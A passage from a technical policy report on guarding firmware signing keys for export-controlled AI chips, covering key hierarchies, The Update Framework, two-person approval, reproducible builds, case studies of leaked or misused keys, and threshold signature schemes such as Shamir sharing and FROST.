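Most manufacturers would gladly accept that exchange, but it is less attractive for AI chips, because 100,000 chips is about as many as xAI's Colossus data center had when it opened in 2024. If the groups follow regions, someone with one leaked key could remove the controls on every governed chip in a country. Assigning chips to groups at random would work better, because the owner of 10,000 chips could then use one stolen key to remove the controls on only about 250 of them. However, a large owner would need each release in 40 signed versions, or one version with 40 signatures.

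Jetson Thor and Caliptra compare the signing key directly with a fused fingerprint, so their first check doesn't use a certificate chain. Their makers could still divide a fleet by fusing different key lists into different batches. Attackers would then have no root key to steal, but the company would have 40 sets of keys to guard. Keeping them all in one HSM would again give attackers a single target.

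The first thing a chip trusts is also hard to replace. Cooper and colleagues advise against permanent trust anchors, because nobody can repair a device after the matching private key leaks, but key fingerprints fused into a chip are permanent by design. Barker and Barker note that replacing a compromised root usually involves expensive physical work on every system that trusts it, which may justify elaborate precautions.

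A signing key's certificate can carry an expiry date, but a chip needs a trustworthy clock to enforce it, and the chip's owner usually controls the host computer's clock. Enforcing the date might also stop old firmware from starting once the certificate expired. A chipmaker can get much of the benefit of short-lived keys by destroying each private key on schedule and not checking dates at boot.

### The Update Framework

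The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for software updates that limits the harm from any one stolen key. Justin Cappos and other security researchers began developing it around 2010. Docker adopted it for packaged software, and a version called Uptane is used for cars. TUF divides the work of authenticating updates among four roles, each with its own keys, signature threshold and expiry date. The settings below are illustrative.

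| Role | What its keys sign | Possible setting | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys and thresholds for every role | 3 of 5 keys, offline, expires in a year | Replace all the other keys and take over |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of approved releases | 2 of 3 keys, offline, expires in three months | Approve a false release, but not deliver it |
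| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current targets files | 1 key, online, expires in a week | Almost nothing |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot file | 1 key, online, expires in a day | Hide new releases for a while |

A device starts an update with a root file it already trusts. If a newer root file exists, the device accepts it only if enough keys from the old file and enough from the new one have signed it. Next, the device fetches the timestamp file, rejects it if it has expired or is older than the last one, and uses it to find the right snapshot. It then uses the snapshot to find the targets file, which gives the hash of the release. At each stage the device checks signatures, version numbers and expiry dates.

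To install malicious software without the root keys, an attacker needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys together. The last two are kept on servers connected to the internet, so most of the security comes from the offline targets keys. The short expiry dates counter another attack, in which someone who controls the network keeps sending a device old files so that it misses security fixes.

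Chip designers could adopt the separation of roles with little change. The rule for changing root keys would also stop one rogue signer from rewriting the list.

TUF's expiry mechanism is harder to apply to AI chips. It protects users who want updates, but an owner who wants to avoid them can set the host's clock back or never run the update program. Petrie's metered licences work better because they don't depend on the host's clock. If the TUF check is in updatable firmware, the holder of the firmware key can remove it as easily as they could remove a licence check.

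### Two people

Two-person integrity is the rule that nobody performs a sensitive task alone. The US military adopted it for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. US rules for storing and handling the most sensitive cryptographic keys also require two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

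In a signing office, one employee submits a release and another approves it. Many HSMs can enforce this separation by requiring several operators' smart cards before they sign. Unlike in a threshold signature scheme, the whole key still sits inside one device, so a flaw in the HSM could let someone bypass both operators.

Requiring two approvers greatly reduces the risk of a malicious signature only if they are independent. If one employee in a thousand would knowingly sign a malicious image, two acting independently would both do so in one case in a million. But employees of one company share a manager, an employer and usually a government, so anyone who can give an order to one can give it to the other. A second Nvidia employee can protect Nvidia against a rogue colleague, but restraining the chipmaker or its government requires a second approver who answers to someone else.

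Habit weakens the rule further. Someone who has approved 200 harmless releases is unlikely to look closely at the next one, particularly when a security fix is waiting. A key hierarchy helps protect the root key, which signs so rarely that each use can get close attention, but it doesn't solve this problem for weekly releases.

The most serious limit is that the second person often can't tell what the HSM is about to sign. The screen may show a file name and a SHA-384 digest (96 hexadecimal characters), both from the build server. If an intruder has replaced the image there, two honest approvers can find that the digests match and sign the intruder's firmware. This arrangement fails the military rule because neither person can tell that something is wrong.

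### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can produce an image that is identical bit for bit. Ordinary builds often differ because the tools insert the current time or folder names, or add files in an arbitrary order. Developers remove these differences by setting a fixed date, sorting the files and using the same version of every tool. Developers at the Tor Project and Debian have worked on this for years.

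Reproducible builds let the second approver check an image without trusting the first one's computer:

1. The chipmaker gives the approver the source code, the build instructions and a list of tools.
2. Each side compiles the code on its own machine.
3. They compare digests of the two images before anyone adds a signature.
4. If the digests match, the approver authorises the HSM to sign that digest and no other, reading it from the approver's own machine.

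An intruder would now have to corrupt both build machines in the same way. If the approver worked for a regulator, the regulator would also know which source code the chips were about to run.

A match shows that the image came from the source code, but that code may still be bad, so someone competent has to review it. In Petrie's example, an employee hides a flaw in a genuine release, and that release would pass this test. Both sides might also use a compiler with the same hidden back door, a danger that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Building with a second, unrelated compiler can help expose it.

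The commercial obstacle may be larger than either of these. Firmware source code contains trade secrets and can help an attacker find weaknesses, so a chipmaker would be reluctant to give it to a foreign regulator. The code could stay at the chipmaker's offices if an inspector ran the build there, in a closed room and on a machine that both sides had examined. The inspector would still need enough time and skill to read the code.

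### What chipmakers disclose

Much of the detailed public guidance concerns the factory, where someone who burns the wrong fingerprint into the fuses can defeat every later control. Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning*, written for Jetson customers, treats the factory floor as a possible security risk. The device maker encrypts the fuse data with a key held in its own HSM server, and the chip decrypts the data with its own copy of that key. According to older Nvidia documentation, each device has 64 of these factory keys, and Nvidia's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning* offers device makers a unique key on request.

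Open Se Cura, an open-source hardware project from Google, entrusts device secrets to an appliance connected to an HSM on the manufacturing floor rather than to the chip foundry or the assembly and test company. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, test equipment writes the boot-key fingerprints into the fuses, and an HSM later endorses each chip's identity certificate. A regulator inspecting a batch's fuses would therefore need to check the key fingerprints too, either on the test floor or in a sample of finished chips.

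These documents don't describe how Nvidia signs firmware for its own data center GPUs. They don't specify how many people must approve a release, what level of HSM holds the key, whether a root key stays offline or whether one key covers several products. AMD's identity certificates don't show how its staff approve firmware either. Outsiders can't judge from this material whether either company follows the NIST guidance.

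Chipmakers have a fair reason for some secrecy, since a full description of how they guard their keys would help an attacker choose whom to bribe or hack. But they could still show the details to auditors. The CA/Browser Forum lets certification authorities keep their business continuity and security plans out of public view if their auditors can see them. Regulators would learn far more from a similar arrangement for firmware keys than they can from product manuals.

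Nvidia has less to keep secret about products where it doesn't hold the key. According to Nvidia's *Understanding Security*, the company writes the read-only boot code for its DRIVE car computers, but that code checks the next program against a key the device maker has fused into the chip. The maker must switch on secure boot during manufacturing, because no later update can do it. Makers of Jetson-based devices also choose their own keys. Companies other than Nvidia therefore already routinely hold firmware keys for Nvidia hardware. But these companies are customers who want their own products to work, while a regulator would hold the key to restrict somebody else's.

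## Case reports: signing keys that were stolen, leaked or misused

Reports of thefts and leaks are better evidence of how companies guard signing keys in practice than standards, which describe how they should. None of the public cases involves the firmware key of an AI chip. The closest involve keys for Nvidia's Windows drivers, the start-up firmware of PCs and servers, and the sign-in system of Microsoft's cloud.

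| Case | Key | How custody failed | Time until discovery | What the key exposed | Could the holder revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2022 | Two keys for Windows drivers and programs | Intruders copied them from the company's network | Days, because the thieves boasted | Windows computers | Yes, but attackers went on using them |
| MSI, 2023 | Keys for PC firmware, including four that the hardware checks | A ransomware gang copied them | Weeks, once the gang published them | At least 116 MSI products | Not the four, on machines already sold |
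| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys for PC firmware | Manufacturers left them in finished products, and somebody posted one online | A year or more for the posted key | Almost 850 models | Yes, if the owner installs an update |
| Microsoft, 2023 | A key for consumer sign-in tokens | Unknown | A month after the first known use, perhaps two years after the theft | Almost any Exchange Online mailbox | Yes, within two weeks |
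| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight keys for issuing certificates | A script shortened them until anyone could guess them | Almost 18 months | Visitors to any website, and users of signed programs | Yes, within hours in two major browsers |

### Nvidia's drivers and MSI's motherboards

In February 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and began to publish what it had copied. HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* put the first release at 20 GB out of a supposed terabyte. The release included two code-signing certificates that Nvidia had used for Windows drivers and programs, one valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Nobody has reported that the group also got a key for GPU firmware.

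Malware signed with Nvidia's leaked certificates appeared within days, according to ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepts some drivers signed with certificates issued before 29 July 2015. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* found that criminals tied to the Cuba ransomware were still using one of the certificates in September 2022, after it had been revoked, presumably because they expected some computers to accept it. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, lists 45 sightings of files signed with the leaked certificate, the latest in March 2026. Volunteers contribute the samples, so the true number is probably higher.

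Nvidia had little need for either private key by 2022. If it had destroyed them when the certificates expired, in line with NIST's guidance, Lapsus$ could not have stolen them.

The group threatened to publish the files unless Nvidia removed the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 30 graphics cards, according to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*. Evading a restriction on training AI models would probably be worth much more than evading a limit on mining.

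The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, did more lasting damage because it included keys that the hardware itself checks. In April 2023 a ransomware gang called Money Message copied 1.5 terabytes of MSI's files. The gang asked for $4 million, MSI didn't pay, and the gang began to publish, as Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* reported. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, a review by two researchers at the firmware security company Binarly, list what the archive contained:

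- four private keys for Intel Boot Guard, which affect 116 MSI devices
- 27 keys for signing firmware images, which affect 57 MSI products
- one Intel key for manufacturers, which affects 14 devices from several companies

In an earlier post, Binarly (2023) gave the number of products for Boot Guard as 166 instead of 116. The lower number is probably right, since Help Net Security also got it from Binarly at the time.

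Boot Guard checks a PC's first firmware before the processor runs it, using a key whose fingerprint is stored permanently in fuses. MSI therefore couldn't withdraw the four keys from machines it had already sold. It told customers to download firmware only from its official website, but that advice wouldn't deter a chip owner who wants to install a forged version.

The gang found the keys among source code and other company files, so MSI must have kept copies outside any HSM. The keys were still in use two years later. Matrosov and Pagani scanned their firmware collection and found that the share relying on leaked Boot Guard keys peaked in releases from around 2023 but was still above zero in those from 2025.

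### Keys that companies gave away

Some keys have leaked without anyone breaking in. In October 2022 a GitHub user named LCFCASD posted 6 GB of firmware files for Intel's Alder Lake processors. The files included five Boot Guard private keys and a key for another Intel component. The six keys together affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel. Matrosov and Pagani say it is unclear whether the user acted by mistake or out of malice.

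In early 2025 Binarly learned that Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, had left two Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security flaws, warned that the damage might extend beyond Clevo's own products. Binarly found that the same keys had been used to sign 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices.

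The largest case of this kind involves test keys. A PC's Platform Key is the master key for Secure Boot, the system that controls which programs may run before Windows or Linux starts. American Megatrends International (AMI) writes basic firmware that PC makers adapt. AMI's sample code came with a test Platform Key, which the makers were supposed to replace with their own. Many didn't, even though the key's certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

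Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports that more than 10% of the tens of thousands of firmware images it scanned, from roughly the previous decade, used an untrusted Platform Key. Binarly found 22 such keys in almost 850 devices, the first from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. The same key could appear in both gaming laptops and server motherboards. Binarly sells software that detects such problems, and its percentage refers to images in its own collection, not to computers in use, but several manufacturers confirmed that some of their products were affected.

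One of the private test keys leaked when an alleged employee of a firm that develops devices for other brands posted source code containing it on GitHub. Slides from Binarly (2025) date the post to January 2023. A four-character password protected the file containing the key. The code stayed online for at least four months before its author removed it, and nobody reported that it contained a Platform Key until Binarly did in 2024.

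The industry had known about the test keys since a public vulnerability notice in 2016. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 and then rose again, and Binarly suspects that companies simply forgot. The replies collected in CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) give another explanation:

- AMI replied that it supplies test keys for development and not for production.
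- Intel replied that it no longer supports the listed products.
- Supermicro replied that its latest firmware fixes the problem.
- Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, replied that all independent firmware vendors have had a customer fail to replace test keys at one time or another.

Each reply is reasonable by itself, but the owner of an unsupported machine is left without help. A scheme that splits key management among a chip designer, a server maker and a regulator could easily have the same gap.

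PKfail was fixable because the Platform Key is in rewritable memory, where an update can replace it. Microsoft and its partners released a tool that does this. The share of affected firmware dropped sharply after Binarly's announcement, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device among that year's releases. PC makers and owners both wanted the repair, which helped.

On some Supermicro servers, Binarly found that a test key marked "DO NOT TRUST" had signed the start-up code of the small computer that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. Supermicro answered that the key hadn't leaked and had the same protection as a production key. Binarly's Matrosov and Pagani accept that the key hadn't leaked but dispute that it was equally protected, because the production key's certificate has a shorter life and appears to come from an HSM. When they checked again months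 later, Supermicro's newest firmware still used the test key.

AMD, which makes AI chips as well as ordinary processors, used an example key from a NIST publication in its signature check for processor microcode. Google's security researchers could use the published key to forge microcode updates that the processors accepted. They didn't need AMD's private signing key, which apparently stayed secret, so storing that key more securely would not have prevented the forgeries. AMD's first advisory named only its server processors, and a later one added its Ryzen PC chips.

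### The Microsoft key that should have retired

The most thorough public investigation of a stolen signing key is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a former US panel of officials and private experts. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, used a Microsoft key to forge tokens, the short signed messages that servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. The group used them to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and read the mail of Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips.

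Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It changed its consumer keys by hand, but stopped changing them after a faulty change contributed to a major outage in 2021. It had no automatic system to alert staff that an old key was still active. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the validation code let it open business and government mailboxes as well.

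A chipmaker would also be tempted to put off rotating its keys, because a mistake during rotation could stop customers' chips the same day, while an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. Automatic rotation, which Microsoft already had in its business system, reduces that temptation because the procedure is practised regularly.

The State Department noticed odd mailbox activity on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known intrusion. Microsoft had not detected the theft. The department caught the activity only because it paid for a premium log and had written its own alert rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. Few other customers had the log, and even fewer studied it.

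Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had got out. In September 2023 it announced that the group had most likely taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure, which it could have reached when it broke into Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a dump containing the key, but it corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. It also told the board that a malicious insider was unlikely, but it couldn't rule one out because it had no logs that could establish how or when the key was stolen.

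Revoking the key was easy by comparison, because Microsoft's own servers checked the tokens. The company blocked the key centrally in late June without asking customers to install anything, and saw the group fall back on phishing almost immediately. The old key then helped investigators find victims, because Microsoft's systems no longer signed anything with it and every token that carried its signature was therefore a forgery. A chipmaker could use a retired firmware key in the same way if it could see what runs on its customers' chips.

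The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It recommended practices it had found at other cloud companies, including isolated key storage, narrowly scoped keys and a record of every credential issued. A licensing authority could similarly record every licence it issues. If chips reported the serial numbers of the licences they were using, the authority could then detect a forged licence on any connected chip.

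### A ceremony that produced guessable keys

The failure at eMudhra, an Indian certification authority, began with new keys, certified HSMs and a formal key ceremony, whereas Microsoft's involved an old system that nobody had modernised. On 30 April 2025 eMudhra staff generated 16 keys on one maker's HSMs and planned to move them to another maker's. Keys didn't transfer easily between the two products, so staff wrote a script to move them and tried it out during the ceremony.

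One faulty line of code cut eight of the private keys to a single byte, according to The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026). A byte has only 256 possible values, so anyone with the public certificates could find each key by trying every value. The Hacker News did this and found keys ranging from 4 to 237.

The keys still made valid signatures. Nobody compared the public key in each certificate with the one the HSM had generated, which would have exposed the error immediately. Two annual audits also missed it. The company had a warning in June 2025, when some signatures failed to verify, but it re-signed the files with the weak keys. The company says the HSMs worked correctly throughout.

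A researcher called Wayne reported the compromise of eight eMudhra certificate authority keys on 17 October 2026 by signing a message with each one. Two of the keys were for code signing and six were for websites. Chrome blocked the six website keys in less than two hours, and Firefox finished distributing its own block about three hours after learning of them, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Public certificate logs contained no website certificate from any of these keys before Chrome's block.

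In November eMudhra revoked eight more authorities that it had earlier called unaffected. The same script had copied parts of their keys into an ordinary computer's memory, and the company couldn't prove it had handled the keys properly.

Browsers fetch their block lists automatically, so the mistake caused little known harm. The same mistake could be permanent on an AI chip, because the factory may burn a key's fingerprint into millions of chips before anyone notices the key is weak. A second team should test every key with different software before the factory burns in its fingerprint.

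### When the key is safe and the signature is wrong

Attackers often don't need a copy of the signing key. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence altered a program on the build server of SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software. SolarWinds then signed the result as a normal release. Up to 18,000 customers installed affected versions after March 2020, and the hackers then broke into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The attack went unnoticed for about nine months, until a customer, the security company FireEye, discovered it.

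In a similar case in 2018, attackers sent malware with genuine ASUS signatures to owners of ASUS computers through the company's own update service. The Russian security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019 and counted more than 57,000 installations among its own users, although the attackers were interested in only about 600 particular machines. Because the attackers had altered an old ASUS program instead of a new build, Kaspersky inferred that they had reached the signing server but not the build server. It is not known whether they also copied the keys.

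An HSM could not have prevented either attack if the signing requests came through the normal channel, because it signs whatever digest an authorised account submits. Revoking a certificate also blocks good releases signed with it, so SolarWinds had to re-sign its products with a new certificate in 2021.

Human or automated review before signing can fail too. Microsoft examines Windows drivers from other companies and signs those that pass. Sophos investigated the group that had used Nvidia's leaked certificate and found eleven versions of the group's malicious driver. Seven carried Microsoft's signature and one carried Nvidia's. The group had first used stolen certificates, then got approval from Microsoft, a more trusted signer. A regulator that signs firmware written by others would be in Microsoft's position but would know less about the code.

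The example closest to chip governance was an accident in which nobody stole a key or broke a cipher. In early 2021 Nvidia limited the speed at which its RTX 3060 graphics card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia said the limit relied on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware (PC Gamer, *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*). Within weeks Nvidia itself released a test driver that lifted the limit on most of these cards. It said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (TechSpot, *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. A governance scheme would need to test for accidental loosening of its limits at least as carefully as for malware.

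Attackers in 2026 also went after the systems around the key:

- On 31 March an automated workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a common programming library. The workflow had access to a signing certificate, according to OpenAI's *Axios developer tool compromise*. The Hacker News' *OpenAI revokes macOS app certificate* (2026) reports that the company found no sign of altered software, and that Google attributed the attack on Axios to North Korean hackers. OpenAI revoked the certificate anyway.
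- In July Antipov (2026), in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*, reported that hackers had reached a system at DigiCert, a large certification authority, through a screenshot attached to a support request. The report links the break-in to 75 stolen signatures and to malware that gets past Windows' defences.
- In October The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) described a master key that nobody had revoked after it leaked. The attackers used it to steal access tokens and then published a malicious release of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to AI models. The master key was an access credential and not a signing key, but the result for users was much the same.

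OpenAI's response seems right for an ordinary app. It had no proof of theft, but replacing a certificate required little more than asking users to update. A chipmaker with four keys in its chips' fuses would find it much harder to revoke one on suspicion.

### Insiders

Employees with signing access have misused it. In September 2015 Google discovered from public logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certification authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Symantec said that employees had created it during a test, and it dismissed them. It first counted 23 improper test certificates, but further checks found another 164 for real domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. The keys had stayed in Symantec's custody and there was no sign of criminal intent, but for some time the company didn't know how much its staff had signed.

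An insider who acts deliberately can stay hidden longer. Eddie Tipton, a security director at the US Multi-State Lottery Association, planted code in its number generators that made the results predictable on a few days of the year. An outside laboratory had examined the software. Tipton and several associates collected prizes from 2005 onwards, and investigators discovered the scheme only after a suspicious attempt to claim a $16.5 million jackpot from a 2010 draw. The case involved no signing key, but a chip engineer who hid a weakness in a genuine firmware release would be doing much the same thing.

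There is no publicly known case of an insider at a chipmaker abusing a firmware key. The clearest candidate for insider abuse in the firmware industry is the alleged employee who posted the AMI test key, but that looks more like carelessness than sabotage. Chipmakers do have disloyal employees. In August 2025, for example, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former engineers at TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, over the theft of secrets about its newest production process.

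The lack of a known case is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose ten chipmakers had each signed firmware for 20 years with no known abuse, for a total of 200 company-years. If every abuse came to light, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of abuse would be about 3/200, or 1.5% per company per year. If only one abuse in ten came to light, that limit would rise to about 15%.

Detection could easily be that poor. A chip smuggler who bought a forged release from an employee would have every reason to keep quiet, and a company that found out might prefer a private dismissal to a public trial. The motive has also been weak until now, because a GPU firmware key doesn't yet unlock export-controlled computing power, but licensing would make the key worth money.

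### Why the cases can't supply a failure rate

The same few mistakes recur at very different companies. Nvidia and Microsoft kept keys past their useful life. MSI and Clevo left private keys among ordinary files. PC makers shipped test keys, and one key often covered so many products that a single leak affected several brands. An HSM and a strict retirement date would have prevented or limited several of these leaks, but not the malicious releases at SolarWinds or the bad script at eMudhra. These cases are good reasons to ask a prospective key holder about old keys, backup copies and test keys before more exotic threats.

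These cases can't show how often keys are lost, because nobody knows how many firmware keys exist or how many have stayed safe for decades. Some losses are also missing from the record. Lapsus$ and Money Message announced their thefts, the Clevo and AMI keys were in files that researchers could download, and Storm-0558 used its key against a customer with unusually good logs. A thief who used a GPU firmware key only on chips in a private data center would leave none of these clues.

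The cases also over-represent PC makers, because researchers can collect PC firmware in bulk and scan it for known keys. AI chip firmware has received far less outside scrutiny. GPU makers may be absent from the record because they protect their keys better, or only because fewer people have looked. A government choosing a key holder can't reliably estimate the risk of theft. It would do better to assume that at least one key will leak during a chip's working life, and to ask each candidate how it would detect a leak and what it could still do afterwards.

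## Theory: splitting a signing key among several holders

If at least one key is likely to leak during a chip's working life, it would help to make a single leak harmless. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1970s by dividing a key among n holders so that any k of them can use it together, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

### Shamir's scheme

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock documents in a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. This would take 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial instead of locks and gives each holder a single number, called a share.

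Suppose the secret is 11 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo the prime 17, meaning we keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. A real key needs a far larger prime.

1. A dealer picks two random coefficients, say 1 and 3, and forms the polynomial q(x) = 11 + x + 3x². The secret is q(0).
2. The dealer gives the holders q(1) to q(5), which are 15, 8, 7, 12 and 6.
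3. Three points are enough to fix a quadratic. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute q(0) as 3 × 15 − 3 × 8 + 1 × 7 = 28, which is 11 modulo 17.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 depend only on which holders take part. Without the third holder, the first two can compute 3 × 15 − 3 × 8 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, so they know the secret is 4 plus the third holder's share, modulo 17. But each of the 17 possible values of that share gives a different secret, so they know no more about the secret than an outsider does. More computing power or better mathematics wouldn't help them, which is unusual in cryptography.

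Holders needn't have the same number of shares. Suppose a chipmaker gets three shares, three regulators get one each, and signing requires five shares. The chipmaker then needs the cooperation of any two regulators to sign, and the regulators can't sign without the chipmaker.

### The moment of reassembly

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share. A signing device reads any three cards, rebuilds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy.

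Shamir pointed out that the device contains no secret when idle, so nobody has to protect it from inspection. It does need protection from tampering, because an altered device could keep the key, and anyone who retrieved that key could then sign alone. A chip checks only the signature, so it would accept one made this way. The dealer could also keep a copy of the key when creating the shares.

A witnessed ceremony, like those for the root key of the domain name system, makes it harder to copy the key secretly. That may be good enough for a backup that the holders rebuild once a decade. But a firmware key used to sign updates every few weeks would give an attacker a dozen or more chances a year to copy it.

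### Creating a key that nobody has seen

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Five holders who want a 3-of-5 key can proceed as follows:

1. Each holder secretly picks a random quadratic polynomial.
2. Each sends every other holder the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number. Each also publishes commitments to the coefficients, which let the recipients check their values without learning the polynomial.
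3. Each holder adds up the five values, including their own. The total is that holder's share.

The shares lie on the sum of the five polynomials, so the key is the sum of the five constant terms. If those were 2, 9, 4, 16 and 14, the key would be 11 (45 modulo 17), but nobody computes that sum. The holders can work out the public key from the commitments, and the factory can fuse the public key's fingerprint into the chips.

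### Signing with FROST

A threshold signature scheme lets the holders sign without rebuilding the key. One of the best documented is FROST, which Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specified for an internet research group in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*. They leave the choice of distributed key generation method to the user.

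FROST makes Schnorr signatures. A single Schnorr signer with key s picks a one-time random number r and computes a public value R from it. The signer then hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c, and computes

z = r + cs

The signature is the pair (R, z). Because the formula only adds secrets together and multiplies them by a public number, several people can each compute part of it. In FROST they do so in two rounds:

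1. Each participating holder i draws two one-time random numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends commitments to them to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends the message and the full list of commitments to all participants. Each holder checks the message, then computes R, c and a personal "binding factor" ρᵢ. The holder returns zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ and deletes the random numbers. Here sᵢ is the holder's share and λᵢ is the multiplier from Shamir's scheme.

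The coordinator adds up the replies to get z. With the toy shares and c = 5, the last terms for holders 1, 2 and 3 are 225, −120 and 35. They add up to 140, which is 4 modulo 17, the same as 5 × 11. So the signature is correct even though nobody has computed the 11. The random numbers hide each holder's term from the coordinator.

The binding factor ties the random numbers to one message and one group of signers. This stops an attacker from combining pieces of several signing sessions into a forgery, which was possible with some earlier schemes. Even a corrupt coordinator working with k − 1 corrupt holders can't forge a signature. But any participant can make a signing attempt fail by sending a bad reply, and the coordinator then has to identify that participant and start again without them.

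A FROST signature can be verified as an ordinary Ed25519 signature, but no chip's public documentation lists that format. FROST also works on the P-256 curve, but it still produces Schnorr signatures, and Jetson Thor expects ECDSA.

*Thresholding Post-Quantum Signatures* (De Sclavis, Nardelli and Pedicini, 2026) notes that efficient threshold schemes also exist for RSA and ECDSA. In the simplest RSA version, every holder must take part in signing. The holders have numbers that add up to the private exponent d. Each holder raises the padded digest h to the power of their own number, and multiplying the results gives hᵈ, the normal signature. Nvidia's Hopper chips could therefore check a jointly made signature without modification.

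For chips already sold, the chipmaker has had the whole key from the start, so it could divide the key among five holders and secretly keep a copy. This can be ruled out only if the holders generate a new key together, and that key's fingerprint then has to go into new chips.

### One joint signature or several separate ones

The chip could instead check several ordinary signatures and count them, as in Petrie and Aarne's design. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (Porechna, 2026) compares these two approaches with a third, in which an HSM holds the whole key and signs after k people approve.

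| | Threshold signature | List of signatures | HSM with k approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the chip's signature check | None | It must recognise n keys and count to k | None |
| Can anyone sign alone? | No, if the holders generated the key jointly | No | Yes, anyone who takes control of the HSM |
| Evidence of who signed | None in the signature | One signature per signer | The HSM's own log |
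| Replacing a holder | New shares, same public key | New list of keys in the chip | New list of approvers in the HSM |
| Changing the algorithm | New shares and a new signing protocol | Each holder switches separately | New key in the HSM |

In every case, the chip must also support the new algorithm. Porechna found no design that produces signatures an unmodified verifier accepts, prevents any one holder from signing alone, and can change algorithms without new threshold machinery. The survey doesn't prove that such a design is impossible.

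Counting signatures slightly complicates the chip's first check, which runs in read-only code where nobody can fix a bug. Three ML-DSA signatures of the size Caliptra uses would also take up 13,881 bytes, compared with 4,627 for one. Neither drawback looks prohibitive, since Caliptra already checks two signatures.

Accountability is a stronger reason to prefer a list of signatures to a threshold signature. If three of five holders approve a malicious release, the list identifies them. A threshold signature looks the same whichever three took part, so all five can deny taking part. The coordinator could keep the individual replies as a record, but a coordinator involved in the plot would delete them.

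Changing the holders is awkward under both designs. With Shamir's scheme, the group can issue new shares from a new polynomial with the same constant term, and the chips need no change. However, in a 3-of-5 group, former and current holders could still combine three old shares and sign. To prevent this, at least three of the five old shares must be erased, but holders cannot prove that they have erased theirs.

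With a list, removing a departed holder's key takes an update, which an owner who benefits from a corrupt ex-holder won't install.

On a new chip, a list seems better for the firmware key, because rival holders will want to know who signed what. A threshold signature makes more sense when the designer can't or won't change the read-only code but can still fuse a new fingerprint into the next batch.

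### Authorizing and blocking

Under a k-of-n rule, any k holders can authorize a signature and any n − k + 1 can block one. Raising k makes forgery harder and blocking easier. If each holder has an independent probability p of being compromised and u of being unavailable, then

P(forgery) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

P(blocked) = Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n

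where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. Take p = 5% and u = 10%. For three of five, the forgery sum is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%.

| Rule | Enough holders compromised to forge | Too few holders available to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
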